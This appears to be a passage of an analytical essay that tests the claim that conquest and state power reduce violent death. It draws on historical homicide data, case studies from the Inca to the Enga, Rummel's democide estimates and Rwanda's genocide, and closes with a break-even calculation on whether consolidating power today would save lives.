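The timing gives the theory some support. In late fourteenth-century Zurich, a butcher named Welti Oechen stabbed to death another butcher who had called his family villains. The judges ruled it an honourable manslaughter, and Oechen paid the victim's family and went on living respectably. Zurich stopped treating such killings as honourable between 1480 and 1530, and during the sixteenth century courts in much of Europe no longer let families settle killings and began to punish killers as criminals. Sweden set up royal courts of appeal in 1614,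 1623 and 1634, which reviewed every capital case in their districts. Stockholm and two other towns in the kingdom had homicide rates of 30 to 60 around 1600. The rates dropped steeply from about 1620, and the national rate was 1.3 by 1754. Two Swedish historians whom Eisner cites saw no growth in state intervention that could explain the drop and credited the Lutheran church, but the new courts look like such growth.

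England fits less well. Its Norman conquerors unified the kingdom early, and the crown alone had jurisdiction over homicide, which is close to the conquest and monopoly of justice that Morris describes. Yet two centuries after the conquest, England's homicide rate was still around 23. That was lower than the continental averages, so royal justice may have helped, but most of the fall came much later.

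The prediction about place fits the evidence worst. England and the Low Countries led the decline, but England had a small bureaucracy and little armed force at home, and the Low Countries were a loose association of largely independent units with no strong central power. Italian cities had plenty of police, with one for every 145 to 800 inhabitants, and their states were no less bureaucratic than England's or Sweden's. Surgeons in late sixteenth-century Rome still reported 25 to 35 killings a year. Eisner converts this into a rate of 30 to 70 per 100,000 inhabitants, a rough figure because estimates of the city's population almost triple within a decade.

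National statistics from after unification give better Italian evidence. In 1880–84, the homicide rate was 45.1 in the district of Palermo and 3.6 in the district of Milan, though both were under the same government. A defender of the state explanation can fairly reply that the government had little authority in Sicily. But this changes the theory, because homicide then depends on whether people bring their quarrels to the state, and a ruler can have many policemen without achieving that. The historian Peter Blastenbrei, who studied the Roman records, thought that northern Europeans increasingly accepted the state as legitimate, while southern Europeans were deeply estranged from theirs.

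The evidence on class is the strongest support for Elias's theory. Today most violent offenders are poor, but medieval ones came from every rank. Nobles made up 4 percent of the population of Venice between 1324 and 1406, and they committed 22 percent of recorded assaults, 20 percent of rapes and 4 percent of murders. The courts probably missed much violence among the poor, so the true gap was smaller. In Amsterdam, wealthy churchgoers gave up violence after 1620, while poorer men went on fighting with knives for several more decades. In Sardinia, the upper class did not give up violence in this way. The island's 6,000 or so nobles committed 51 homicides between 1767 and 1789, or 37 per 100,000 a year, about the same rate as everyone else there.

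In *Tendencias historicas y diferencias transnacionales en los homicidios*, a lecture from about 2014, Eisner argues that elites have to become peaceful before a whole population can. He compares general homicide with violent deaths among 1,513 European rulers and among the men in a British biographical dictionary. The order of events fits Elias's theory that kings forced the change on elites, but doesn't prove it, because nobles and rich merchants also got schooling and new manners before others did.

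### Schools, churches, trade and doctors

Better wound care explains little of the early decline. In seventeenth-century Castile, about 37 percent of homicide victims died at once and another third within a day. Modern surgeons would save many of the rest, but most historians think medicine did not greatly improve survival before the late nineteenth century. By then, most of the decline in northern Europe had already happened.

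Schooling is a better candidate. In Eisner's lecture, the number of books printed per person accounts for 54 percent of the variation in homicide rates in European regions between 1450 and 1800. The proposed explanation is that reading trains people in patience and self-control. But almost anything that grew steadily over those centuries, including the state, would also correlate with falling homicide.

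Protestant churches preached sobriety and self-examination, and England, the northern Netherlands and Sweden were all Protestant. But the homicide rate in Catholic Brussels fell from about 20 per 100,000 in the fifteenth century to about 10 in the sixteenth and 4 or 5 in the seventeenth, so Protestantism can't have been necessary for the decline. Catholic reformers, however, were pressing for similar discipline. Adam Smith credited commerce with bringing order, since people who live by trade have reason not to fight their customers. This explanation fits Amsterdam and London but not the trading cities of medieval Italy, where homicide rates were high.

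Eisner concluded in 2001 that schools, religious reform and workshop discipline all sustained self-control alongside the state's monopoly on force. This is plausible but hard to refute, because the causes arrived together and researchers mostly proposed them after seeing the trend. The evidence against harsh punishment as the cause is clearer. Executions and homicide became rarer over the same centuries, although Hobbes expected terror to keep the peace, and Eisner knows of no historian who thinks executions did much to reduce crime.

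The effect of policing is somewhat easier to separate from other causes in the nineteenth century. In *Modernity Strikes Back?*, Eisner (2008) followed nine countries with continuous national statistics and found that their average homicide rate fell from about 2.4 in the 1880s to about 0.8 in the 1950s. Police forces grew but were small by later standards, and governments were imprisoning and executing fewer people. Most of the fall came from fewer men killing other men in public. Among Swiss men in their twenties, the rate dropped by 94 percent in eighty years. Eisner credits an ideal of self-control, family life and respectability that schools, churches and unions taught. The decline continued under democracies, monarchies and dictatorships. Eisner warns against equating it with civility, since populations with very little murder also took part in deportation and mass killing.

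### The rise from the 1960s to the 1990s

Homicide then increased under some of the strongest states in history. Eisner found that, across fourteen European countries since the Second World War, the lowest five-year homicide rates averaged 0.71 per 100,000 people, around 1960, and the highest averaged 1.78, around 1992. Police forces were larger than ever, and no Western European government had lost control of its territory. The extra victims were again mostly men in public places. In England and Wales, the risk for men aged 20 to 40 rose five- to sevenfold, while killings within families fell moderately. The homicide figures probably understate how much violence increased, because surgeons were saving more of the wounded. Recorded robbery grew far more than homicide.

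This rise doesn't refute the claim that states ended medieval levels of killing, since even its peak was far below Eisner's average for the seventeenth century. But it makes it hard to argue that every increase in a government's power reduces homicide further. Economic hardship is also a poor explanation, since the rise began more than a decade before the 1973 oil crisis and also reached countries such as Sweden, where the welfare state stayed intact. Eisner thinks that the culture of self-control weakened and later partly recovered. His evidence is how often certain words appear in English books, a very indirect measure of how young men behave.

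### Trust in government

Another answer is that people kill less when they trust their government and one another. In *Government Legitimacy, Social Solidarity, and American Homicide in Historical Perspective*, the historian Randolph Roth (2024) names four conditions that have accompanied low homicide among unrelated adults over 450 years: stable government, trust in those who run it, fellow feeling among citizens, and a social order that people accept as fair. His best example is colonial New England, where the homicide rate was over 100 per 100,000 adults before 1637. It fell to between seven and nine for the next four decades and to about one by the end of the eighteenth century. Roth found that a sudden drop within this period coincided with a surge of Protestant and racial solidarity, not with stronger courts or better policing. Two wars and a revolution helped to pacify the colonists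 by uniting them against Native Americans, the French and their own Catholic king.

For more recent times, Roth relies on the criminologist Gary LaFree, who compared American homicide with survey answers from 1958 to 2002. The share of people who trusted the government to do right most of the time accounts for 66 percent of the variation in the homicide rate. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because both series made one long swing over those decades, and two such series often correlate by chance. Roth also accepts that violence destroys trust, so some of the influence runs the other way.

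Comparisons across countries do not rely on a single long-term trend. Nivette and Eisner (2013), in *Do legitimate polities have fewer homicides?*, scored 65 countries on whether the state obeys its own laws, whether its values match those of its citizens, and whether people behave as if they consent to it. The more legitimate states had fewer homicides, after controls for other known predictors. *The Belief in State Legitimacy and Homicide* found a similar link in 86 countries, whatever their level of democracy, and *Police legitimacy and homicide* found one for trust in the police in 100 countries. Such comparisons are weak evidence about causes. In a 2011 review, summarised in the blog post *Does democracy really exacerbate homicide?*, Amy Nivette criticised research of this kind for small and unrepresentative samples, vague measures and too few studies that follow countries over time.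 Neumayer, in *Good policy can lower violent crime*, tracked as many as 117 countries from 1980 to 1997, which removes the effect of any fixed national culture, and found that good governance lowers homicide.

Autocracies are the main difficulty for the argument from trust. Brookings (2017) reports that LaFree and Andromachi Tseloni studied 44 countries between 1950 and 2000 and found less homicide in stable democracies and stable autocracies than in countries in between. Roth adds that homicide fell in the early years of both Napoleon's rule and Mussolini's. *Due Process and Homicide* (2019) offers a way to reconcile the two sets of results, arguing that some regimes of every type give people fair legal procedure and that people who expect a fair hearing take their disputes to court. Roth also notes that some groups with little reason to trust their rulers, such as nineteenth-century Irish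 Catholics and enslaved African Americans, killed one another less often than their oppressors killed one another, perhaps because oppression united them.

### How much coercion explains

No study has measured how much of the decline came from force and how much from consent, and the medieval figures are too poor to allow it. Force matters most where nobody is in charge, as on contested frontiers and in civil wars. Homicide there can reach tens or hundreds per 100,000 people, and a government that establishes uncontested authority removes the main reason for such rates. Force probably also did much to end feuding among nobles.

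The further fall, from around ten per 100,000 to around one, followed coercive power much less closely. It came early in lightly policed England and late in heavily policed Italy. It seems to have depended on people taking insults to court or ignoring them, because they expected fair treatment and no longer lost standing by refusing to fight. The stable autocracies show that this kind of consent doesn't require elections, but a ruler can't produce it simply by adding police. A new power that took over a country with working courts could therefore easily increase homicide, however many police it had. Roth counts hostile military occupation, along with revolution and civil war, among the conditions in which killing between ordinary people goes up.

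## Comparing peoples before and after conquest

European homicide records begin long after kings had taken power, so they can't show what happened when a conqueror first arrived. Comparing one people before and after a conquest comes closer to testing whether conquest brings peace, because their land and customs mostly stay the same. But the result depends on when the comparison starts. A conqueror who arrives during a long war will seem to have brought more peace than one who arrives in a quiet decade.

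### The Andes before and under the Inca

The best skeletal record of a conquest is from the Andes, where the Inca came to rule most of the highlands and coast in roughly the century before the Spanish arrived in 1532. Archaeologists there have two separate measures of danger, the number of skull fractures and whether people lived on open ground near their fields or on walled ridges stocked with slingstones.

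By both measures, the highlands were most dangerous just before the Inca conquests. The archaeologist Elizabeth Arkush, whose work *Broken Skulls and the State!* summarises, found injuries in over 30 percent of skeletons dating from 1000 to 1450 in some highland regions. In Andahuaylas, west of Cuzco, more than half of 222 adult skulls had fractures. Weston McCool and colleagues examined 267 skulls from the Nasca highlands of Peru, and UC Santa Barbara's *A History of Violence* reports that over 13 percent of the people there could expect to die violently. At the total death rate that Thomson and Halstead assume for foragers, that would be about 400 violent deaths per 100,000 people a year. Most of the fatal blows landed on the back of the head, which suggests the victims were running away. Females aged 13 to 20 had the highest share of fatal injuries.

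Under the Inca, people in much of the central and southern highlands left their hilltops for undefended sites lower down. Some Spanish chroniclers wrote that the Inca ordered these moves, though people who no longer feared raids also had good reason to live near their fields. The Chimu had built an earlier empire on the north coast. They probably executed almost 200 men and boys on a beach at Punta Lobos, but settlements in several of the valleys they ruled also lost their defences after the conquest.

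Skull injuries are weaker evidence than the hillforts that conquest brought peace. At San Pedro de Atacama in northern Chile, the share of people with injuries fell from about a third to 4 or 5 percent, but the decline began before the Inca arrived. Around Cuzco, 24 percent of adults had skull injuries before the empire and 23 percent during it, and severe injuries became more common. This is probably because the Inca sent local men to fight in distant campaigns. Villages could therefore have become safer while some of their men died on the frontier, much as Baten and colleagues suspect happened in the Bronze Age Middle East.

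The choice of starting date also makes the Inca look better. The wars of 1000 to 1450 followed the collapse of Wari, an earlier conquest state, so the Inca were partly ending violence that another empire had left behind. A long drought probably made those wars worse. Nobody knows how many people the Inca conquests killed, though chroniclers describe a massacre of thousands at a lake in Ecuador still called Yahuarcocha, the lake of blood. The peace lasted at most a century before two royal brothers fought a civil war, and the Spanish conquest followed at once.

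### Rome and Tokugawa Japan

Rome is Morris's favourite example, but we have no firm numbers for it. No one counted killings in Gaul before or after Caesar conquered it in the 50s BCE. Plutarch wrote that Caesar's armies killed a million people there and enslaved another million, but he was writing about 150 years later, and most modern historians think he exaggerated.

Britain, which Rome invaded in 43 CE and abandoned around 410, offers better evidence. Robert Stephan re-examined a large collection of British skeletons. BMCR's *Violence and inequality* (2025), a review of the book that contains his study, reports that physical violence between people decreased under Roman rule. But health got worse as diet, work and settlement changed, and inequality rose until the empire collapsed. Stephan calls this harm structural violence. It falls outside the definition of violent death used here,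 but it could have shortened more lives than the end of tribal fighting saved. Many of the people who died in the conquest itself are also missing from ordinary cemeteries. Tacitus claimed that the Romans killed 80,000 Britons in the battle that ended Boudica's revolt. Whatever the true number, most of the dead probably never received a normal burial.

Japan is the clearest case of a long peace. Rival warlords fought there for more than a century after 1467. Reason's *Blood and Leviathan*, a review of Morris's book, points out that central power had collapsed under the Ashikaga shoguns even though the steppe nomads in Morris's account barely affected Japan. Three successive warlords then reunified the country. The last, Tokugawa Ieyasu, won the decisive battle in 1600 and destroyed his remaining rivals in 1615. There is no reliable total for the deaths in these wars, but any total should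 include the Koreans killed in the 1590s, when Toyotomi Hideyoshi, the second of the three, invaded Korea with the armies he had united.

In 1638 Japan's Tokugawa government crushed a rebellion at Shimabara and killed perhaps 30,000 people, including women and children. Japan then had no large war for more than two centuries. There are no national homicide figures for the period, so the evidence that war declined is much better than the evidence that private violence did. The Tokugawa never fully absorbed the lords they had defeated. Some 260 lords kept their own domains, but the shogun limited their castles, made them spend alternate years in his capital and kept their families there as hostages. When the regime fell in 1868, the civil war killed roughly 10,000 people. A new national government took over almost immediately, and Japan did not go back to fighting among warlords.

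### The Enga under and after colonial rule

The Enga of highland New Guinea are the only people among these cases whose war deaths researchers counted after the conqueror left. They lived in clans of a few hundred people, which fought over land, pigs and insults. According to Meggitt's encyclopedia entry *Mae Enga*, the central Enga first met European gold prospectors in 1930, and Australia had set up a district headquarters by 1948. Prospectors and patrols shot some highlanders, but Australia never fought a war to take the region. Its armed officers and courts stopped most of the fighting between clans for about a generation. War returned in the 1970s, around independence in 1975.

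At first the renewed fighting killed few people. Dinnen and Forsyth (2024), in *Stop the see-saw*, cite a 1984 review of law and order that described deaths from fighting as insignificant compared with other causes and the absence of guns as remarkable. In 1990 young men took up shotguns and military rifles. Wiessner and Pupu (2012), in *Toward peace*, collected data on 501 wars from the following years. They counted 4,816 deaths between 1991 and 2010, according to University of Utah's *How Tribal Courts Can End War* (2012). The average war killed 19 people in the early 1990s, compared with 3.7 before colonial rule.

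Deaths per war are a poor guide to how dangerous life was, because they leave out how often people fought. The 4,816 deaths come to about 241 a year, or 48 to 60 per 100,000 people in a population of 400,000 to 500,000, the university's figure. The population was probably smaller in the 1990s, but even the 175,000 that Meggitt gives for the mid-1980s would put the rate at only 138. History Reclaimed, a website that defends the record of European empires, quotes Keeley's rate of 320 for the Mae, the central Enga, before colonial rule. If Keeley is right, war killed a larger share of the Enga each year when they fought with bows than after they took up rifles.

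It's hard to be sure that he is. Meggitt counts about 30,000 Mae in 1960, in some 120 clans. A rate of 320 per 100,000 would mean 96 deaths a year and, at 3.7 deaths per war, 26 wars a year. With two clans to a war, each clan would have fought every two or three years. That is possible, but hard to reconcile with the effective peacemaking that Wiessner describes.

There is good evidence that this peacemaking at least limited wars. Wiessner, Tumu and Pupu (2024), in *Historical Ethnography of the Enga Economy of Papua New Guinea*, explain that until about the middle of the nineteenth century, a clan that lost a war could usually move elsewhere. As the land filled up, clans began to pay their enemies for the men they had killed. The payments took two years or more and included extra pigs, so the victim's relatives had a reason to keep the peace while they waited. Because every death was expensive,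 clans also adopted rules against killing women, children and the wounded. Among the Enga, the caging that Morris says produced conquest states led to a system of compensation instead. But the settlements did not cover land, so the same clans could fight over it again.

The courts that later reduced the killing used the same methods. A law of 1974 let local leaders serve as magistrates and apply custom, usually by ordering payment in pigs. By 2006–2010 the average war killed five people, and the share of wars with more than 50 deaths had fallen from 9 percent to 1 percent. The number of wars kept rising until about 2009, so the courts at first ended wars early and only later prevented them. Wiessner also credits Christianity and exhaustion. The courts' effect is hard to isolate because people turned to them when they were already tired of fighting.

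This peace did not last either. Forsyth, Kipongi and colleagues (2024), in *Putting Data Around Intergroup Violence and Sorcery Accusation–Related Violence*, searched Papua New Guinea's two daily newspapers and found reports of 1,896 deaths in group fighting between 2018 and 2022. Enga had the most incidents, 79 out of 281. The count is rough because the researchers recorded "many" deaths as ten, and they think it misses a lot of deaths. About one in six incidents concerned elections, so the modern state has given clans something new to fight over. UCDP, a conflict database at Uppsala University, estimates that a single massacre in Enga in February 2024 killed 60 to 70 people. ReliefWeb's *Enga Province, Papua New Guinea* (2026) describes sustained low-intensity warfare in which fighters systematically target civilians.

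Elsewhere in the country, some of the colonial peace may only reflect a change in what killings were called. Roscoe (2014), in *The End of War in Papua New Guinea*, notes that open battle returned to the highlands but apparently not to the lowlands, where people had mostly fought by ambush. During fieldwork in the lowlands, he saw armed gangs ambush travellers from other communities and the victims' villages retaliate much as they had before colonial rule, but officials called this crime. A full violent death rate would include such killings whether they were called war or crime, but Papua New Guinea doesn't even have reliable murder statistics.

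### Conquests that brought mass death

A conquest that kills many people can still save lives if the peace afterwards lasts long enough. Suppose that it kills D of every 100,000 people and lowers the violent death rate from b to a. If the population stays the same size, then

years needed to make up the deaths = D ÷ (b − a)

A fall from 277 deaths per 100,000 people a year, the adjusted estimate for early farmers, to 75, the rate for the twentieth century, would be a very large improvement. Even then, a conquest that killed 5 percent of the people would need about 25 years of peace to prevent as many deaths as it caused, and one that killed 25 percent would need about 124 years. The formula can't be used to settle the moral question of whether saving lives later makes up for the lives lost in the conquest.

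The Mongols conquered most of Asia between 1206 and 1279. Writers often estimate that 30 to 40 million people died, but that figure is based largely on Chinese population registers. These recorded over 100 million people around 1200 and about 60 million in 1290. The later registers missed many people who had fled or become dependants of Mongol lords, and famine and disease killed many others. Persian chroniclers reported more than a million dead at single cities, which is probably more people than lived there. How many died is unknown, but it was certainly millions.

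Historians speak of a "Mongol peace" from roughly 1260 to 1350, when merchants could cross Asia under Mongol protection. The evidence for it is about trade and travel. Nobody has measured violent deaths, and the Mongol khans were fighting one another by 1262. Their rule over a united China lasted 89 years and ended in widespread rebellion. If the conquest killed a quarter of the Chinese, that was too short a time to make up for the deaths, even with the very large improvement assumed above. The real improvement must have been smaller, because most Chinese had already been living under organised states. Such states were not reliably gentler conquerors than the Mongols. *Social complexity is not strongly predictive of indiscriminate killing of wartime enemies* compares many cultures and reports the main finding stated in its title. It also describes how Egyptian pharaohs justified slaughtering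 defeated enemies as a defence of order.

Estimates of the population of the Americas in 1492 run from under 10 million to over 100 million, and many scholars now favour 50 to 60 million. By the early seventeenth century the population had probably fallen by 80 to 90 percent, mainly because of smallpox, measles and other infections that were new to the continent. A count of violent deaths excludes deaths from these diseases, but it clearly includes those from the siege of the Aztec capital in 1521, which may have killed 100,000 people or more.

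Forced labour and hunger are harder to separate from disease, because starving and overworked people die more easily of infections. But smallpox can't explain all the deaths. On Hispaniola, the first island Spain colonised, a Spanish count in 1514 found only about 26,000 native Taíno, out of a population that had probably been in the hundreds of thousands. The first recorded smallpox epidemic came four years later. Earlier infections may have gone unrecorded, but killing, hunger and forced labour in the gold mines clearly caused much of the decline. If such causes accounted for even one in twenty of 50 million deaths across the Americas, they killed 2.5 million people.

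Spanish rule ended the wars between native states in central Mexico, and the region had no war on that scale again until the war of independence, which began in 1810 and killed hundreds of thousands. By the formula above, such a long peace could offset the violent deaths of the conquest, but not the deaths from the epidemics, which the Spanish caused by arriving but did not intend.

The Congo Free State has the weakest claim to have pacified its people. King Leopold II of Belgium ruled it as his private possession from 1885 to 1908, and his agents forced villagers to collect rubber by taking hostages, burning villages and shooting people who failed to deliver. The often-quoted loss of 10 million people is based on a Belgian commission's guess in 1919 that the population had halved and a count of about 10 million in the 1920s. Some demographers think the loss was much smaller, and all these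 figures include the effects of famine, sleeping sickness and a fall in births as well as killings. Slave traders had been raiding the east before Leopold's army defeated them, but the army then inflicted its own violence over a much larger area. The worst of the killing subsided after the Belgian government took over in 1908, although forced labour continued.

### Could peaceful union have done the same?

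Among modern states, size is a poor predictor of safety. Norway and Slovenia have a few million people each and homicide rates of around 1 per 100,000 or lower, while Brazil has more than 200 million people and a rate of about 20. The economist John Quiggin (2019) observes in *No true war is bad?* that two or three dozen states now occupy the territory of the Roman Empire, although Morris's theory seems to predict that centuries of war would have produced larger ones.

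The break-up of modern empires also did not return people to earlier levels of violence. Some break-ups were terrible. The partition of India in 1947 killed between 200,000 and 2 million people, and the wars in Yugoslavia in the 1990s killed more than 100,000, but Czechoslovakia split in 1993 without any fighting. Russia's homicide rate more than doubled after the Soviet Union fell, to about 30 per 100,000 in 1994, but that is still around a ninth of the estimate for early farmers. Most of the new governments inherited courts, police forces and borders, but fighting did come back in Enga, where the colonial state had never built much.

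Morris's defenders can answer that the small, safe states inherited an order that conquest had built. Norway spent centuries under Danish kings, and Slovenia under the Habsburgs. This is a good reply about how states began, but it gives no reason to think that people who already have a working state would be safer in a bigger one.

Some peoples joined larger unions by agreement. The five Iroquois nations of what is now New York State formed a league, probably before Europeans arrived, and largely stopped killing one another. They used a system of condolence and compensation like the Enga's. Swiss cantons, Dutch provinces and American states also formed unions by treaty. The countries that founded what became the European Union have not fought one another since, and Quiggin points out that they formed it to avoid war.

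Morris replies that force lay behind such agreements. In the essay that Gulf News reprinted, he argues that people almost never give up the freedom to harm one another unless they have lost a war or fear they are about to. There is a lot of historical evidence for this. The Dutch united against Spain and the Swiss against the Habsburgs. European integration began after the Allies had conquered Germany, and American troops protected it. Agreements also sometimes broke down, as in the American Civil War, which killed about 700,000 people. The Iroquois league also attacked outsiders, destroying the neighbouring Huron confederacy in 1649.

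But the reply supports a different claim from the one Morris began with. If fear of an outside enemy is enough to make people unite, then nobody has to conquer them. The Allies could have annexed West Germany, as a conquest state would have done, but they let it join a union instead. And since almost every people in history has had some enemy to fear, a theory in which fear of defeat counts as a form of war is very hard to refute.

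The evidence on peaceful union is also incomplete. Reason's review argues that networks of small states, such as those in medieval Europe and in Southeast Asia between the seventh and fifteenth centuries, could sustain themselves without an empire, but acknowledges that nobody knows how many people their constant small wars killed. The Italian cities had some of the highest homicide rates in Eisner's series. Before modern times, agreements between neighbours seem to have limited violence more often than they ended it, and no voluntary union is known to have pacified as many people as Rome or the Inca probably did.

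### What the cases share

Where conquest seems to have reduced violence, the conqueror mostly ended long-running wars among many small groups and then stayed to keep order. The Mongols in China and the Spanish in Mexico and Peru conquered people who already lived under large states, so they had less disorder to remove. Rome only partly fits this pattern, because it also destroyed well-organised states such as Carthage, and seven famous cases are too few to prove a rule. The cases also suggest that peace outlasts a regime when another working government takes over quickly, as in Japan in 1868.

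| Case | Before | Deaths in the conquest | Violence under the conqueror | When the rule ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andes under the Inca, to 1532 | Raids and small wars after Wari's collapse | Unknown | Fewer raids on villages; skull injuries mixed | Civil war, then Spanish conquest |
| Roman Britain, 43–c. 410 | Rival tribes | Unknown; ancient figures unreliable | Fewer injuries, worse health | Inequality fell; trend in violence unclear |
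| Tokugawa Japan, 1600–1868 | Over a century of war between lords | Unknown; many more in Korea | Two centuries without a large war; homicide unknown | Short civil war, new national government |
| Enga under Australia, c. 1948–1975 | Frequent clan wars | Few | Little open fighting for a generation | War returned, later with guns |
| Spanish Americas, from 1492 | Large states in Mexico and Peru | Tens of millions, mostly from disease | Long peace in central Mexico | Wars of independence |
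| Congo Free State, 1885–1908 | Kingdoms and slave raids | Disputed; possibly millions under the regime | Mass killing and forced labour | Belgium took over; the worst killing subsided |
| Mongol China, 1279–1368 | Two large states | Millions; total unknown | Safer trade routes; death rate unknown | Widespread rebellion, new dynasty |

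## Adding the killings that states commit

Homicide statistics leave out most of the people governments kill. A fall in homicide therefore makes a population safer only if the state responsible for it kills fewer people than it saves.

In *From Warre to Tyranny* (1997), the sociologist Mark Cooney looked at both kinds of killing together. He reviewed evidence from anthropology, criminology and political science on war, rebellion, homicide and execution, including comparisons of whole cultures and of modern countries. He found that lethal conflict tends to follow a U-shape. It is common where there is no state authority, less common in states that are not very centralised, and common again where authority is extremely strong or centralised. Hobbes's theory implies instead that killing should keep falling as the state grows stronger.

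Morris's history is mostly about the left side of this U, where people without a state come under one. AI-enabled consolidation would usually begin near the bottom and move a country toward the right side. LaFree and Tseloni found little homicide in stable autocracies, so homicide alone probably doesn't explain the rise on the right, and killing by governments must account for much of it. Cooney's review can't show that centralisation itself causes the killing, because the most centralised states of the last century also had revolutionary ideologies, and several fought in world wars. Deliberate famine and forced labour, which killed most of Stalin's and Mao's victims, also don't fit neatly into any of Cooney's four categories.

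### Estimates of state killing

The best-known totals come from the American political scientist R. J. Rummel, who used "democide" to mean the intentional killing of unarmed people by governments. He included deliberate famine, deaths in labour camps and killings by rebels who control territory, but not soldiers who die in battle. In *20th Century Democide*, a chapter of his book *Death by Government* (1994), he estimated that governments killed almost 170 million people between 1900 and 1987, and thought the number could conceivably be near 360 million. He attributed 151 million of the deaths to fifteen regimes that each killed at least a million people, and put battle deaths over the same period at about 38.5 million.

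Rummel collected more than 8,100 published estimates covering 219 regimes and groups. For each one he set a low and a high figure, chose what he considered a cautious figure in between, and added these up. On a web page also titled *20th Century Democide*, he later raised his total for the whole century from 174 million to 262 million. He added 38 million deaths from Mao's famine of 1958–62, none of which he had counted before, and 50 million for colonial rule. These two additions make up a third of the new total.

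Barbara Harff, a political scientist who studies genocide, wrote in 1996 that Rummel nearly always chose numbers close to the highest guesses. She has since become more sympathetic, because few killers count their victims and nobody can produce precise global figures. Dulić (2004), in *Tito's Slaughterhouse*, checked Rummel's sources for communist Yugoslavia and found that he had relied largely on hearsay and on claims by highly biased writers. After Rummel responded, Dulić complained in *A Reply to Rummel* (2004) that the response had avoided this central point. The objection is serious because the middle of a range is still distorted if the top of the range is propaganda.

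Rummel's largest single error is probably his estimate that the Soviet camps killed almost 40 million people. Soviet archives, which opened around the time he was writing, record roughly 1.6 million deaths in the camps between 1930 and 1953. The archives omit many people who died in transit or soon after release, but they can't plausibly be too low by a factor of twenty-five.

Even so, governments clearly killed more people in the twentieth century than murderers did. The world's population averaged about 2.7 billion between 1900 and 1987, so Rummel's 170 million deaths come to about 72 per 100,000 people a year. Even if his figure is twice the true one, the rate is 36, which is still higher than the 10 to 20 that Thomson and Halstead's guess implies for homicide. Adding Rummel's 72 to battle deaths and homicide gives a violent death rate of about 100. That is well below the 277 estimated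 for early farmers but about the same as the 103 estimated for people before farming. Using Rummel's highest total, the violent death rate would be about 180.

There is no usable rate of state killing for earlier conquest states. Rummel and Horowitz's *Over 133,147,000 Murdered Pre-Twentieth-Century Democide* gives a range of 89 million to 260 million deaths before 1900 and warns that its central figure can't even approximate the true number. The deaths are spread over such a long time, and so many are missing from the count, that they can't be weighed against the private violence that Rome or the Inca may have prevented.

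Rummel concluded that "power kills, absolute Power kills absolutely". In his figures, democracies committed about 1 percent of democide, almost all of it against foreigners in wartime. His low estimate of the total killed by totalitarian regimes exceeds his high estimate for other authoritarian regimes. Errors like those in the Yugoslav figures could exaggerate this gap but are unlikely to account for all of it.

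Harff objects that a regime's power permits mass killing but doesn't cause it. Saudi Arabia is among the most authoritarian states, yet its executions number only in the hundreds. Democratic Sri Lanka killed between 13,000 and 30,000 people while suppressing a rebellion in 1989–90. In the research she cites, mass killing is more likely just after an abrupt change of power, in civil wars where the regime faces a strong armed challenge, and under rulers who represent an ethnic minority or hold an ideology that excludes part of the population. Rummel would accept some of this, since he thought absolute rulers also needed a triggering event. Both views imply that a violent seizure of power by an ideological group is especially dangerous.

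### Obedience and genocide in Rwanda

If power makes killing possible but does not cause it, a strong state may amplify whatever its ruler wants, whether peace or murder. Rwanda is a good place to test this. The Nyiginya kingdom began in a small part of central Rwanda and conquered the rest between 1700 and 1897, when Germany colonised the country. It had a standing army and a simple bureaucracy, but no writing or money. Its only public service was defence against outsiders.

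*The Origins of Violence in Rwanda* (Heldring 2019) measures the old kingdom's presence in a district as the number of years between the district's annexation and 1897. The study covers 50 districts containing 1,449 sectors, each the size of a large village or a few small ones. It measures participation in the 1994 genocide using the records of village courts that tried the participants. On average, these courts prosecuted 8 percent of a sector's population for organising the genocide, killing people or trying to kill them. The share was about 3 percentage points higher for each additional century of the kingdom's presence.

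The kingdom might have chosen to conquer places that were already different. To account for this, Heldring predicted the date of annexation from each district's distance to Nyanza, an early royal capital that matters little today. Land near Nyanza was no more densely settled or fertile than land elsewhere. With this method, an extra century under the kingdom raises the share of people prosecuted by 8 percentage points, doubling it.

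The effect reversed in 1990–93 and 1995–2000, when the government was fighting rebels and wanted ordinary people to stay loyal. In those years, an extra century under the kingdom meant 37 percent fewer violent events. Heldring says the government pursued peace in these periods, but that description is too favorable because it also killed civilians. The reversal is the most convincing part of the study, because a fixed feature of a district, such as an old feud or poor soil, should have pushed violence in the same direction throughout. Both effects were also stronger where more households owned a radio and could hear what the government wanted.

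*State Capacity and Violence*, an earlier version of Heldring's study, attributed the same pattern to state capacity. His later evidence points to obedience. He asked 420 people near the kingdom's eighteenth-century border to play a game in which they could gain by breaking a rule while nobody was watching. Those on the side the kingdom had ruled longer followed the rule more often, and where people were born mattered more than where they live. Local public services and government spending did not differ between the two sides. As *Problematizing state capacity* points out, the national government still needed a great deal of capacity to organise the genocide, but villages differed in how readily people obeyed.

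A long history of strong government doesn't always leave people more obedient. In a similar experiment, descendants of the Kuba kingdom, in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, were less likely to follow unenforced rules. Heldring suggests that Kuba laws and courts took the place of social norms, whereas the Nyiginya state had no formal rules and had to strengthen those norms to get people to obey.

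Obedience did reduce some private violence in Rwanda. After the 2003 constitution criminalised violence against women, women in villages with a longer history under the kingdom were less likely to suffer abuse from their partners. But the genocide killed between 500,000 and a million people in about a hundred days, or roughly 6 to 12 percent of Rwandans, and violence inside the country in the other years killed far fewer. If obedience doubles a very large number of deaths and cuts a much smaller number by a third, it causes many more deaths than it prevents.

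### A ledger of lives saved and lost

Suppose that a new government in a country of 100 million people cuts homicide from 30 to 1 per 100,000 a year, a smaller fall than El Salvador has had since 2015. It saves 29,000 lives a year. If it then kills 5 percent of its people once, 5 million die, which cancels about 172 years of those savings. Deaths during the takeover itself would come on top. The yearly chance of mass killing at which the expected gains and losses are equal is

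break-even chance = lives saved per 100,000 a year ÷ deaths per 100,000 in the mass killing

Here that is 29 ÷ 5,000, or about 0.6 percent a year, which compounds to a 25 percent chance over fifty years. The table shows the results under different assumptions.

| Fall in violent deaths per 100,000 a year | Share killed in one mass killing | Lives saved a year | Years of savings cancelled | Break-even chance a year |
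|---|---|---|---|---|
| 277 to 30 (early farmers under a first state) | 5% | 247,000 | 20 | 4.9% |
| 30 to 1 | 1% | 29,000 | 34 | 2.9% |
| 30 to 1 | 5% | 29,000 | 172 | 0.58% |
| 30 to 1 | 25% | 29,000 | 862 | 0.12% |
| 6 to 1 (from about today's world average) | 5% | 5,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 to 0.5 (a safe modern country) | 5% | 500 | 10,000 | 0.01% |

Whether a takeover saves lives overall depends heavily on the starting rate of violent death. Ending the violence among early farmers could save more lives than even repeated massacres would take, but a ruler who took over a safe modern country would do net harm if this raised the yearly chance of a massacre by more than one in ten thousand. Even if Morris is right about the first states, that may not give much support to consolidating power today.

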